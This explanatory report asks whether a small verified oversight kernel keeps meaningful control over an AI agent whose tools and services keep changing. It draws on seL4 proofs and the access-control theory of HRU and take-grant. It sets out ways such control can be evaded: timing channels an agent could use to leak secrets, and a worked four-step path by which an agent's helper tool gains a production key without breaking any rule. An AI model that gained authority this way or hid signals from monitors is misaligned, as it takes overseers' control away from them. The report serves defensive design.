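# Can a small protected oversight kernel stay meaningful as the AI system around it changes?

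## What an oversight kernel is, and what it would take for one to keep working

An oversight kernel, or core, is a small, protected piece of software that permits or refuses an AI system's consequential actions, such as sending a payment, deleting a database or putting new code on a live website. The periphery is everything else in the system, including the AI model, its tools and memory, the services it relies on and the code that connects them. The periphery may be large, hard to understand and change from week to week, but the core should change little, if at all, and be simple enough for people to check all of it.

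Security engineers have pursued this idea since the 1970s, long before anyone applied it to AI. They tried to build computers whose safety rests on one small part that somebody can examine completely, so that faults elsewhere do little harm. The idea is attractive for AI because nobody can read a large language model and predict everything it will do, but careful people can understand a few thousand lines of ordinary code. However, an AI system that writes programs can change the software around the kernel daily, and a kernel that keeps permitting exactly the same actions may end up permitting quite different effects.

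### Models, tools, harnesses and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, the model has no memory between calls and no loop of its own. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. A tool is an operation this software offers the model, such as running a command or searching the web. The harness is the software that calls the model, executes its tool requests, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. A model working inside a harness is an agent. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions.

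The terms "harness" and "scaffold" don't yet have settled meanings. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies the model's instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the two words as synonyms on its engineering blog. For questions of oversight, it is more useful to define the harness broadly, as everything in the agent except the model.

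Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent finds and loads when a task requires it. An agent that can write files can therefore extend itself without any change to the model, by writing a skill and later using its scripts as tools.

Agents that write software already edit files, run shell commands, start other agents, install third-party skills and keep notes that outlast the session. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are the jobs of an operating system, and that agents acquired them within about three years, without most of the protections that operating systems gained over five decades. By default, the model's output runs with the full authority of the person whose account it uses.

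An invented case will make the rest easier to follow. A company sets an agent to maintain its web shop and places an oversight kernel between the agent and the machines that matter. The core enforces three rules:

1. The agent may write only in its workspace, a folder that the company has set aside for it.
2. Only the deploy service, a separate program that puts finished software live, may use the production key, the secret that unlocks the live system.
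3. Each deployment needs a signed approval from a human, and the approval names a build, meaning one particular packaged version of the software.

### The trusted computing base

Anyone who relies on these rules also relies on parts outside the core. The processor has to execute the core's instructions correctly, and the operating system has to keep other programs out of the core's memory. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. "Trusted" here means that people have to depend on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) set out what a TCB should contain. The US Department of Defense (1985) then built its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the "Orange Book" it used to grade secure computers, around the term.

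If the TCB is sound, protection doesn't depend on how the rest of the system behaves. Because protection depends on the TCB alone, its size matters. The Department of Defense warned that the more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident that it enforces its requirements under all circumstances.

Testing does not make up for this. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers to expose their weaknesses. Other flaws may remain after engineers repair the ones a team finds. If a team found none, the system's security would still be unknown, but every known team had found some by then. A complete examination would settle more, but people can carry one out only on something small. Researchers have taken it as far as a mathematical proof for the operating-system kernel seL4.

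Designers of recent agent systems draw the line in a similar place. In *Kairos* (2026), the TCB consists of an isolation layer, a monitor and the host machine, and the agent and its model are both untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) also puts the agent outside the TCB, but its list of trusted parts is longer and includes three adapters, a subsystem for code that runs inside the operating system, and the cryptographic routines. The "host" in such a list can mean a whole computer with its operating system, so a monitor of a few hundred lines may depend on millions of lines of other code.

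### The reference monitor and its three requirements

The Air Force faced a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Anderson and the panel behind the report assumed that one of these users might be hostile. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do.

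In this scheme, the active parties are called subjects and the things they access are called objects. A table can hold the rules, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. In the web-shop example, the agent's row would have "write" in the workspace column and nothing in the production key column, and the deploy service's row would have "use" in the production key column. The third rule is harder to fit into the table because it depends on what a particular approval contains as well as on who is asking.

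Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, a requirement engineers also call complete mediation. And it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise no one can know that the checks take place correctly in every case. Because of the second requirement, suspending the check for a group of programs makes the trusted part bigger, since those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

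The report's own example was the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. Several successful break-ins had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

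The same three requirements mean that a core has to sit outside the model. The easiest way to control an agent is to write rules into the instructions that the model reads, but Li and colleagues judge that such rules meet none of the requirements. Other text that reaches the model can override the rules, nothing forces the model to apply them before each action, and nobody can analyse how it will respond to them in all cases.

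### Access lists and capabilities

Systems commonly store the table of rules in one of two ways, and the choice affects how rights spread later. An access control list stays with the object and lists the subjects that may use it. The production key's list, for example, would have a single entry, the deploy service. The alternative is to give each subject a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, so the deploy service would hold one for the key and the agent would not.

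*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues against treating access lists and capabilities as equivalent, as many textbooks have. The two look like the columns and rows of one table, but the paper objects that such a table shows permissions at only one moment. It argues that a complete account of a security mechanism must also specify how the entries may change, and list systems and capability systems have different rules for this. The paper also points to a difference in how programs refer to resources. Under access lists, a program names a resource in one way, usually by file name, and gets its right to use it from somewhere else. A capability both identifies the resource and gives the program the right to use it.

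Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands for copying a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, to show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its files. The first command passes two file names to the program `cp`, which must look them up and open the files itself, so `cp` needs the power to open any file the user might name. In the second, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the open connections to `cat`. `cat` needs no other access for this job, though on today's systems it still runs with all the user's authority.

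A confused deputy is a component that has authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. This can happen when naming a resource is separate from having the right to use it. Capabilities narrow that gap, but a holder may be able to pass them on. This can lead to capability leakage, in which a series of steps that each obey the rules gives a right to a component that was never meant to have it.

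In this report, "capability" always means the security token, and "ability" means what an AI can do. AI researchers usually use "capability" for the second meaning.

### Permission and authority

Permission is what a component may do directly, while authority is everything it can bring about, including through others. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob still has no permission to read the file, but he has authority to read it, which he got without anyone breaking a rule.

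The distinction between permission and authority confuses even experienced people. In the discussion that followed Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a post to a capability-security mailing list, Nicol took permission to be what a policy allows and authority to be what the machinery can actually do. Another participant, Alan Karp, disagreed and gave the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, so someone who analyzed only permissions would conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. But anyone who visits the site sees the contents, because the server reads the file and sends them out.

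Karp added that a component's authority changes when something it calls behaves differently, even if the component's own permission stays the same. The agent in the web-shop example has no permission to use the production key, but it can still get software onto the live site by handing a build to the deploy service once a human has approved it, as the company intends. This matters for oversight kernels because the extent of that authority depends partly on how the deploy service behaves, and the deploy service is in the periphery.

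Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority, which is what it can eventually cause. Authority depends on those permissions and on the behaviour of everything along the permitted paths. A base system, their term for whatever layer sets the rules for the programs running on it, manipulates only permissions. An oversight kernel is a base system in this sense, but the people who install it care about authority.

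### Four conditions

Call the people answerable for an AI system its overseers. For a core to give them real control over the system, four things have to be true, and to remain true as the periphery changes:

1. The core does what its specification says.
2. Nothing outside the core can alter it or anything it depends on.
3. Every consequential action passes through it.
4. What its rules allow remains what the overseers would accept.

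The reference monitor concept covers the first three conditions. Keeping a core small gives people a way to find out whether it is correct, though it doesn't make it correct. The second condition corresponds to tamper-proofing, but goes somewhat further than the 1972 requirement because it includes things a core depends on that Anderson took as given: properly working hardware, physical protection, secure communications and the correct identification of users. The third condition is constant invocation.

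The fourth is different in kind, and it determines whether a core stays meaningful or merely intact. The early literature recognised it. The Department of Defense noted that a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy, which must accurately reflect the laws and regulations behind it. Under its definition of the TCB, correct enforcement also depends on what administrators enter, such as each user's clearance. These requirements fall on people, and no mechanism inside the TCB can meet them. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, has the same limit, because its monitor cannot enforce an intended rule that is missing from the policy.

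Let P be the set of actions that the core's rules permit, and A the set that the overseers would accept if they understood what each action would bring about. The first three conditions ensure that every consequential action that takes effect belongs to P. The fourth requires P ⊆ A, meaning that every permitted action is acceptable. Together, the four conditions ensure that every consequential action that takes effect is one the overseers would accept if they understood its results. But the same action can have different results in different surroundings, so A depends on the state of the periphery, s, and the fourth condition becomes P ⊆ A(s). If the periphery moves to a new state s′, this condition can fail even though the core and P are unchanged.

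This was probably a smaller worry for classified documents, because a secret report remains secret whichever program opens it, and clearances change slowly. An agent's rules refer to things like "deployment", and what a deployment does depends on software that the agent or others working with it may have recently rewritten.

A core that refuses everything satisfies all four conditions, because P is then empty and no change in the surroundings can do any harm. But such an agent is useless. The conditions become hard to keep only because the company wants the agent to get work done, and every useful permission adds an action whose results depend on the periphery.

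### Three changes outside the core

Suppose all four conditions hold for the web shop on the first day. The core is correct, nobody can tamper with it, no consequential action gets around it, and the company is content with everything the three rules allow. Three things change over the following weeks.

The agent writes a helper tool for some repetitive steps and keeps it for later sessions. Next, the test runner, which runs the project's automatic tests, gains plug-ins, optional pieces of code that it loads when it starts. Finally, the deploy service starts accepting build names from a file.

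The core is still, byte for byte, what it was on the first day, and so are its three rules.

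## What a proof about a small kernel guarantees: the seL4 record

Engineers know best how to establish the first condition, that the core does what its specification says. Their best example is the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished a mathematical proof that seL4's code behaves as its specification describes.

seL4 is not itself an oversight kernel. Its rules concern memory, processor time and messages between programs, so a company that wanted to use it for the web shop would run the core as one program on top of seL4 and the agent as another. But seL4 does the same kind of job, since it stands between untrusted programs and the things they want to reach. If a proof can't give overseers what they need here, it probably can't do so for an agent's oversight kernel either.

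Most of the evidence about seL4 comes from the people who made it. Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and June Andronick worked on the original proof. Klein and Andronick now lead Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation publishes the documentation. The proofs have been public since 2014 and a computer can recheck them, so the theorems can be verified without trusting the makers, but the makers' statements about defects and failed attacks call for more caution.

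### What a microkernel leaves out

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware doesn't protect anything from it, so a single bug can do unlimited damage. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. As Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, the usual estimate of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines implies thousands of faults in each.

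A microkernel contains only the code that cannot work outside privileged mode. seL4, a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, gives programs separate areas of memory, lets one program call another, divides processor time among them and passes on signals from devices. It has no file system, no network code and almost no device drivers. These run as ordinary programs, each of which can access only what its capabilities allow. Heiser says this use of capabilities protects seL4 from confused-deputy attacks.

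seL4 even leaves memory allocation to programs outside the kernel. After starting, it hands all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory for it, so no program can exhaust the kernel's own memory.

Moving memory allocation out of the kernel makes the kernel smaller but doesn't shrink the trusted computing base (TCB) by the same amount. Klein, Andronick, Elphinstone and colleagues (2010), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, say that memory allocation remains part of the TCB after the move. But someone can then verify the allocator separately, relying on the kernel's proven behaviour.

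### From the specification to the machine code

Klein and colleagues use a tiny program to show how a proof, which covers all inputs, can catch errors that tests miss. The program divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take every branch. Both tests pass, yet the program fails when the divisor is zero. A good tester would think of zero here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of everything.

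The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation but leaves details open. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to pick any program that is ready. The executable specification settles such details by having the scheduler take programs in turn by priority. The third level is the C code, with its queues and pointers.

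The team then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning the lower level never does anything the upper one doesn't permit. Suppose the code is in state s and the specification is in a matching state σ. For every step s → s′ that the code can take, the specification must have a step σ → σ′ such that s′ and σ′ also match. If this holds for every kind of step, the states keep matching through runs of any length. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks every line of the proof.

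The proof covers the kernel's C code, but the processor runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. The team's compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and its own bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated one of the kernel's operations. Translation validation addresses this risk by checking the compiler's output instead of the compiler. A separate set of tools proves that one particular binary has the meaning that the proof gives to the C code.

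All this could still leave a kernel that faithfully implements a bad specification. The team therefore proved three properties of the specification itself, and refinement carries them down to the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines them as follows:

- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.
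- Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to their resources.

These theorems hold only if the system is configured correctly. Two components are not isolated if the configuration gives one of them write access to the other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between "domains", which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Until 2026, the proof required a single fixed schedule compiled into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026) verified a version that can load schedules while running, so a system can use different timings for start-up and normal operation.

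In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that seL4's proofs cover only some configurations, so downloading seL4 isn't enough to get a verified kernel. Even a system built on a verified configuration isn't automatically verified, because isolation also depends on how users design and initialise the system.

### What the proofs cost

The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years, by Heiser's count, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Klein and colleagues put the total nearer 20 person-years because they include another nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. By contrast, specifying, writing and testing the kernel took about two and a half. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, partly because developers have to extend them whenever they add a feature to the kernel.

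The proof work improved the kernel. While proving that the C code matched the executable specification, the seL4 team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been caught by testing, early use and automatic analysis. Many of the 160 were typing errors or misreadings, but these could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. This supports Anderson's argument that searching for flaws reveals little about the flaws that remain.

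According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. In theory, splitting a specification of size n into k equal and independent parts reduces the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. A microkernel gains little from this because its parts depend heavily on one another.

The same calculation applies to an oversight kernel. Each new kind of action that its designers want it to interpret makes the specification longer. This is a good reason to leave the deploy service outside the web shop's core, even though the shop's safety depends on how that service behaves.

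Verifying very small programs may come to take less work. Heiser's group is building LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4. Most of its modules have fewer than 500 lines. Early trials indicate that automatic tools can verify modules of this size one at a time, because seL4 isolates them from each other. Heiser expects LionsOS to be fully verified in 2027. A core with three rules is probably closer in size to one of these modules than to seL4.

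### Why changes outside the kernel don't undo the proof

The strongest reason to expect the seL4 result to carry over to AI is that Klein and colleagues assumed almost nothing in their proof about the programs that run on the kernel. In their model, a user program may change any memory accessible to it, in any way, between calls to the kernel. The theorem therefore covers harmless, faulty and hostile programs alike.

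The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel follows its specification whatever software runs on top of it. If an agent rewrites its tools, the theorem already covers the new versions, so nobody has to prove anything again.

This is why the changes at the web shop do not affect the first condition. The agent's new helper tool, the test runner's plug-ins and the deploy service's new way of reading build names all change u. Unlike the fourth condition, P ⊆ A(s), the first does not depend on the state of the periphery.

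The proof also does not depend on how capable the attacker is. A more capable AI might break a kernel that human testers could not, but it cannot make a kernel proven correct violate its specification unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Otherwise, it would have to find something harmful that the specification allows.

The security theorems depend more on the periphery than the correctness theorem does. Integrity protects a component from programs that have no right to change it, but programs can pass capabilities to one another while the system runs. So the integrity theorem stays true, but which programs each component is protected from may change.

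### What the proofs assume, and what has gone wrong there

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists places where a fault could still occur, including some in the kernel itself. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access. About 1,200 lines start the kernel. The proofs assume that both pieces of code are correct and that the kernel properly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores for recently used data.

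These assumptions have sometimes been false. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation disclosed a flaw in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors without virtualisation, including the verified ones. A program could keep a capability for a page of memory after removing that page from use, then request cache maintenance on it. The kernel didn't check for this, so the request crashed the whole system. The Foundation rated the flaw critical, though to trigger it a program needed more rights over memory than the usual seL4 frameworks give their components. The crash didn't contradict the theorem, which assumed that cache maintenance was correct.

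The same release fixed a second flaw in verified configurations, again in code that the proofs assume to be correct. When the kernel switched between programs, one program could overwrite a value that another had left in a hardware register. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the unproven code in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues that release fixed.

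The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel. Many devices, such as network cards, could do so because they can read and write memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access, or DMA. A system builder therefore has to leave out such devices or verify the software that drives them. This is an exception to the rule that the proofs hold whatever programs run on the kernel. Many processors have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions take it into account.

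Faulty hardware also voids the guarantee. Heiser mentions radiation, running a processor too fast, and Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory so intensively that neighbouring bits flip. Rowhammer matters most for an untrusted agent, because the agent could carry it out with software alone.

#### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem does not cover information that leaks through timing. Suppose two programs with no permitted way to communicate take turns on one processor. The first fills the cache with its own data. When the second reads some memory, it pushes part of that data out. The first program can then work out which part of memory the second one used by checking which of its own reads have become slow. An agent holding a secret could in principle use this to signal to a program with network access.

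The remedy is called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the shared cache. At every switch between programs, it also wipes the smaller stores inside the processor and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that programs can't learn anything from how long the switch takes. Researchers have built this into versions of seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors, but they haven't finished proving that it works. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 places where the first approach still broke existing proofs. The team has since adopted a different approach.

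One-way communication is even harder. If one program may send data to another through shared memory, but not the reverse, the receiver can signal back anyway, because the receiver's use of that memory changes how fast the sender can read it. Sison reports that the methods available on existing hardware were slow, wasted space or still leaked. The team is now working with a processor design that can wipe chosen parts of the shared cache.

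#### Which versions have proofs

Older accounts of seL4 mention several gaps that have since closed. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. In June 2026 it proved functional correctness on RISC-V, an open processor design, for the mixed-criticality version of seL4, which guarantees processor time to urgent tasks that share a machine with less important ones. It is now adapting the correctness proof to 64-bit Arm.

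Coverage remains uneven, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists translation validation for only two processor families. The table shows the best-covered version for each family.

| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
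| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters for AI agents because x86 processors are common in data centres. All of these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of that design for the third quarter of 2028.

The unproven versions provide a rough comparison, since many of the same people wrote them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash in a multicore version, an error that the proof excludes from verified code. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash on x86 present since version 4.0.0. In 2026 the developers fixed a worse flaw on x86 that let a hostile virtual machine and the program managing it together run their own code inside the kernel.

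The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it does report small defects in every class of code or hardware behaviour that the proofs assume to be correct. Comparing the verified and unproven versions is imperfect because the unproven ones also get less testing and contain more complicated features, but the defects have appeared where the theorems would lead one to expect them.

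### Evidence from attacks and from other verified systems

The best-known trials took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird, using seL4 and other verified components. In 2015 a separate red team had six weeks to try to break into the helicopter's systems. It started with access to one part of the onboard computer system, which a real attacker would have had to gain first, and failed to reach the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter flew while under attack from hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

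DARPA later invited the public to attack the seL4-based system in a "steal this drone" challenge at the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference. Heiser reports that nobody compromised it, and Heiser's *The seL4 Report* (2022) says that it defeated all attacks. Neither account gives the number of participants or the time they had, so the challenge adds little to the HACMS result.

These trials tested whole vehicles, so we can't tell from them how much of the protection came from the kernel and how much from the other new software. The software also stayed the same throughout the trials. Other uses of seL4 are similar. The carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024, and Heiser also lists an aircraft communication system and national security systems. LionsOS fixes its modules and their permitted connections when engineers configure the system. Heiser defends this choice by arguing that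 an embedded system's policies don't suddenly change. An agent that writes its own tools is a different kind of periphery, so seL4's field record provides little evidence about it.

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) tried to measure what a small kernel contributes on its own. They took 115 Linux flaws rated "critical" and judged what each would have done in an operating system built on a microkernel. They concluded that 96% would no longer have been critical and that a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% entirely. Most of the benefit came from isolation, which reduces the harm a flaw can do without removing the flaw. The study is a thought experiment, and one of its authors helped make seL4. It also doesn't count the new flaws that a full operating system on top of seL4 would bring.

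Outside researchers found a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in it. According to the seL4 Foundation, they found none of the errors in CompCert's middle stages that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers, with proofs written by other researchers. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the proven protocols.

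For an oversight kernel, the connecting code is the worrying part. It translates the agent's requests into the terms that the core's rules use, and translates the core's decisions into actions. Verified systems have most often failed in this code, and the risk is greater if the agent can change it.

### What correctness leaves open

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for all purposes". They had proved functional correctness, and "secure" would first need a formal definition, which depends on what the system is for. They added that security, taken seriously, is a question about the whole system, including the people in it. Heiser similarly notes that people can prove that a specification has particular properties, but never that it has all the properties they expect, because an expectation is informal.

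At the web shop, seL4 could keep the agent out of the core's memory and away from the production key. It could also ensure that the agent reaches the deploy service only through the channel the company set up. When the agent sends a build name through that channel, seL4 delivers it exactly as specified, even if the deploy service has changed what it does with build names.

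## Capability leakage: how access rights spread while every rule is obeyed

Programs on seL4 can pass capabilities to one another while the system runs, and the kernel's proofs hold however they do it. The web shop's owners also need to know where the right to use the production key could end up. The core's code fixes the rules for passing rights on, but the answer also depends on which rights each component starts with and which it will pass on, and the code fixes neither.

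### What counts as a leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, defined the problem formally. Their model consists of a table of subjects' rights over objects, which they called the access matrix, and a list of commands that can change it. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or an object.

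At the web shop, one command might let the owner of a resource share the right to use it:

```
command SHARE_USE(giver, receiver, resource)
    if "own" is in cell (giver, resource)
    then put "use" in cell (receiver, resource)
```

A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a matrix cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for r if no sequence of commands, of any length, leaks r, and unsafe otherwise.

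Under this definition, a right leaks even if the same command deletes it a moment later. Harrison and colleagues counted such cases because a real program could copy a file's contents in that moment.

Leaks aren't always bad, since any useful system has to let some rights spread. A deploy service that owns the production key can always share it, so a test that counts every possible leak would always report the key as unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommended deleting from the matrix any subject that the person running the test trusts not to pass the right on, and testing what remains. The result's reliability depends on whether those subjects deserve that trust.

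### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time and changing its internal state according to a fixed table. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a particular final state.

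The matrix imitates the machine as follows:

1. Each tape cell used so far becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject under the head has.
4. Each line of the machine's table becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. If the head moves past the end of the used tape, the command also creates a subject.

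The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible.

The problem remains even if the core's rules never change. Harrison and colleagues constructed a single set of commands that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. No algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether this set of commands is safe.

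People can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but most programming languages have grammars of a kind that people can prove unambiguous. Designers of a core likewise have to choose rules for which a safety test exists.

Harrison and colleagues found two restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. In the first, each command performs a single operation. Their proof of how hard this case is to decide treated rights as if they only accumulated, an error that Tripunitara and Li later corrected in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. This case is too narrow for most real systems, because a program couldn't create a file and become its owner in one step. In the second, no command can create anything, and deciding the case would probably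 take exponential time in general. A ban on creation would also rule out the agent's helper tool, since a new tool that can act is a new subject.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and that informal arguments often miss something an attacker can exploit. Researchers responded by choosing one small set of rules, which became the take-grant model, and analysing it completely.

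The model represents the matrix as a graph. Each subject or object is a point, and an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Two special rights, take and grant, control how all rights spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, which only subjects can apply:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can copy any of y's rights for itself.
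- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its own rights.

These rules allow unlimited creation, but there is a fast test for leaks. In a graph that contains only subjects, x can obtain a right over z if and only if some subject s already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects x to s.

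Rights can move along the chain in either direction, whichever way the arrows point. In Snyder's example, a has only the grant right over c, so a can give rights to c but can't take any from it. But a can create a new object d and give c the grant right over d. If c then puts a copy of one of its rights in d, a can take it from there.

Objects can't apply rules, so a chain through objects has to follow one of a few patterns. The test still takes time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the graph. It assumes that every subject will cooperate, so it finds everything that could happen under the rules, including steps no program would currently take.

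### A path to the production key

Suppose the company uses capabilities to implement its second rule, that only the deploy service may use the production key. At the start, the core gives the deploy service the only capability for the key. After that, the core accepts the capability from any program that holds it. The rule holds on the first day, but the core doesn't check each time that the program using the key is the deploy service.

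Three arrows matter at the start:

- The deploy service has the right to use the production key.
- The agent has the grant right over the test runner, so that it can give the test runner access to the files it should test.
- The test runner has the take right over the deploy service. It needs to read the live site's settings, which the deploy service can read, and somebody chose this as the easiest way to provide them.

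The take right covers everything the deploy service has, including the key. The agent's helper tool can therefore obtain the key in four steps.

| Step | What happens | Rights that permit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent creates the helper and has take and grant rights over it | Any subject may create |
| 2 | The agent gives the test runner the grant right over the helper | The agent's grant rights over the test runner and the helper |
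| 3 | The test runner takes the right to use the key from the deploy service | The test runner's take right over the deploy service |
| 4 | The test runner gives the helper the right to use the key | The test runner's new grant right over the helper |

The deploy service does nothing in these steps and keeps all its rights. Snyder calls this theft because a subject gains a right without any original owner granting it. Snyder also gives a method for finding the fewest subjects that must cooperate. Here there are two, the agent and the test runner.

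The company can close the path by removing the test runner's take right over the deploy service and giving the test runner a direct right to read the settings. No chain of take and grant rights then connects the helper to the deploy service, so no sequence of steps can give the helper the key. The company has to do this before step 3, because after that step the test runner has its own right to the key, and removing the take right doesn't revoke it.

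Whether the path is dangerous depends on the test runner, which has to act in steps 3 and 4. On the first day, it ran a fixed program that only read the settings. The company could reasonably trust it and leave it out of the graph, as Harrison and colleagues recommended, and the test would then find no path to the key. Once the test runner loads plug-ins from the agent's workspace, it runs code that the agent can write. The company now has to put the test runner back in the graph, and the test finds the path. The core and the rights of the deploy service and the test runner have not changed.

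### How seL4 adapts the model

seL4's access rules descend from take-grant. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, describe the main changes. seL4 has no take rule, so a capability moves only when its holder sends it. The create rule requires a capability for memory. A program can't strip individual rights from a capability, but it can remove the capability and make a weaker one. seL4 also has a revoke operation, which removes a whole set of capabilities at once.

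Elkaduwe and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that an algorithm can decide safety under these rules. They also proved that a system builder can set up subsystems that authority can neither enter nor leave. At the web shop, step 3 would fail because there is no take rule. The test runner would instead have to get the deploy service to send it the capability.

That proof concerned an abstract model of the kernel. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved a property called authority confinement for the kernel's C code in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*. Under this property, whatever a program does, rights don't spread beyond what a policy written by the system's designers allows. The policy is a simplified graph that groups the system's many objects into a few components.

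If one component can send capabilities to another, the theorem applies only to policies that treat each as having complete control over the other. The theorem then doesn't protect them from each other, so a designer who wants to keep the agent and the deploy service apart can't let either send capabilities to the other.

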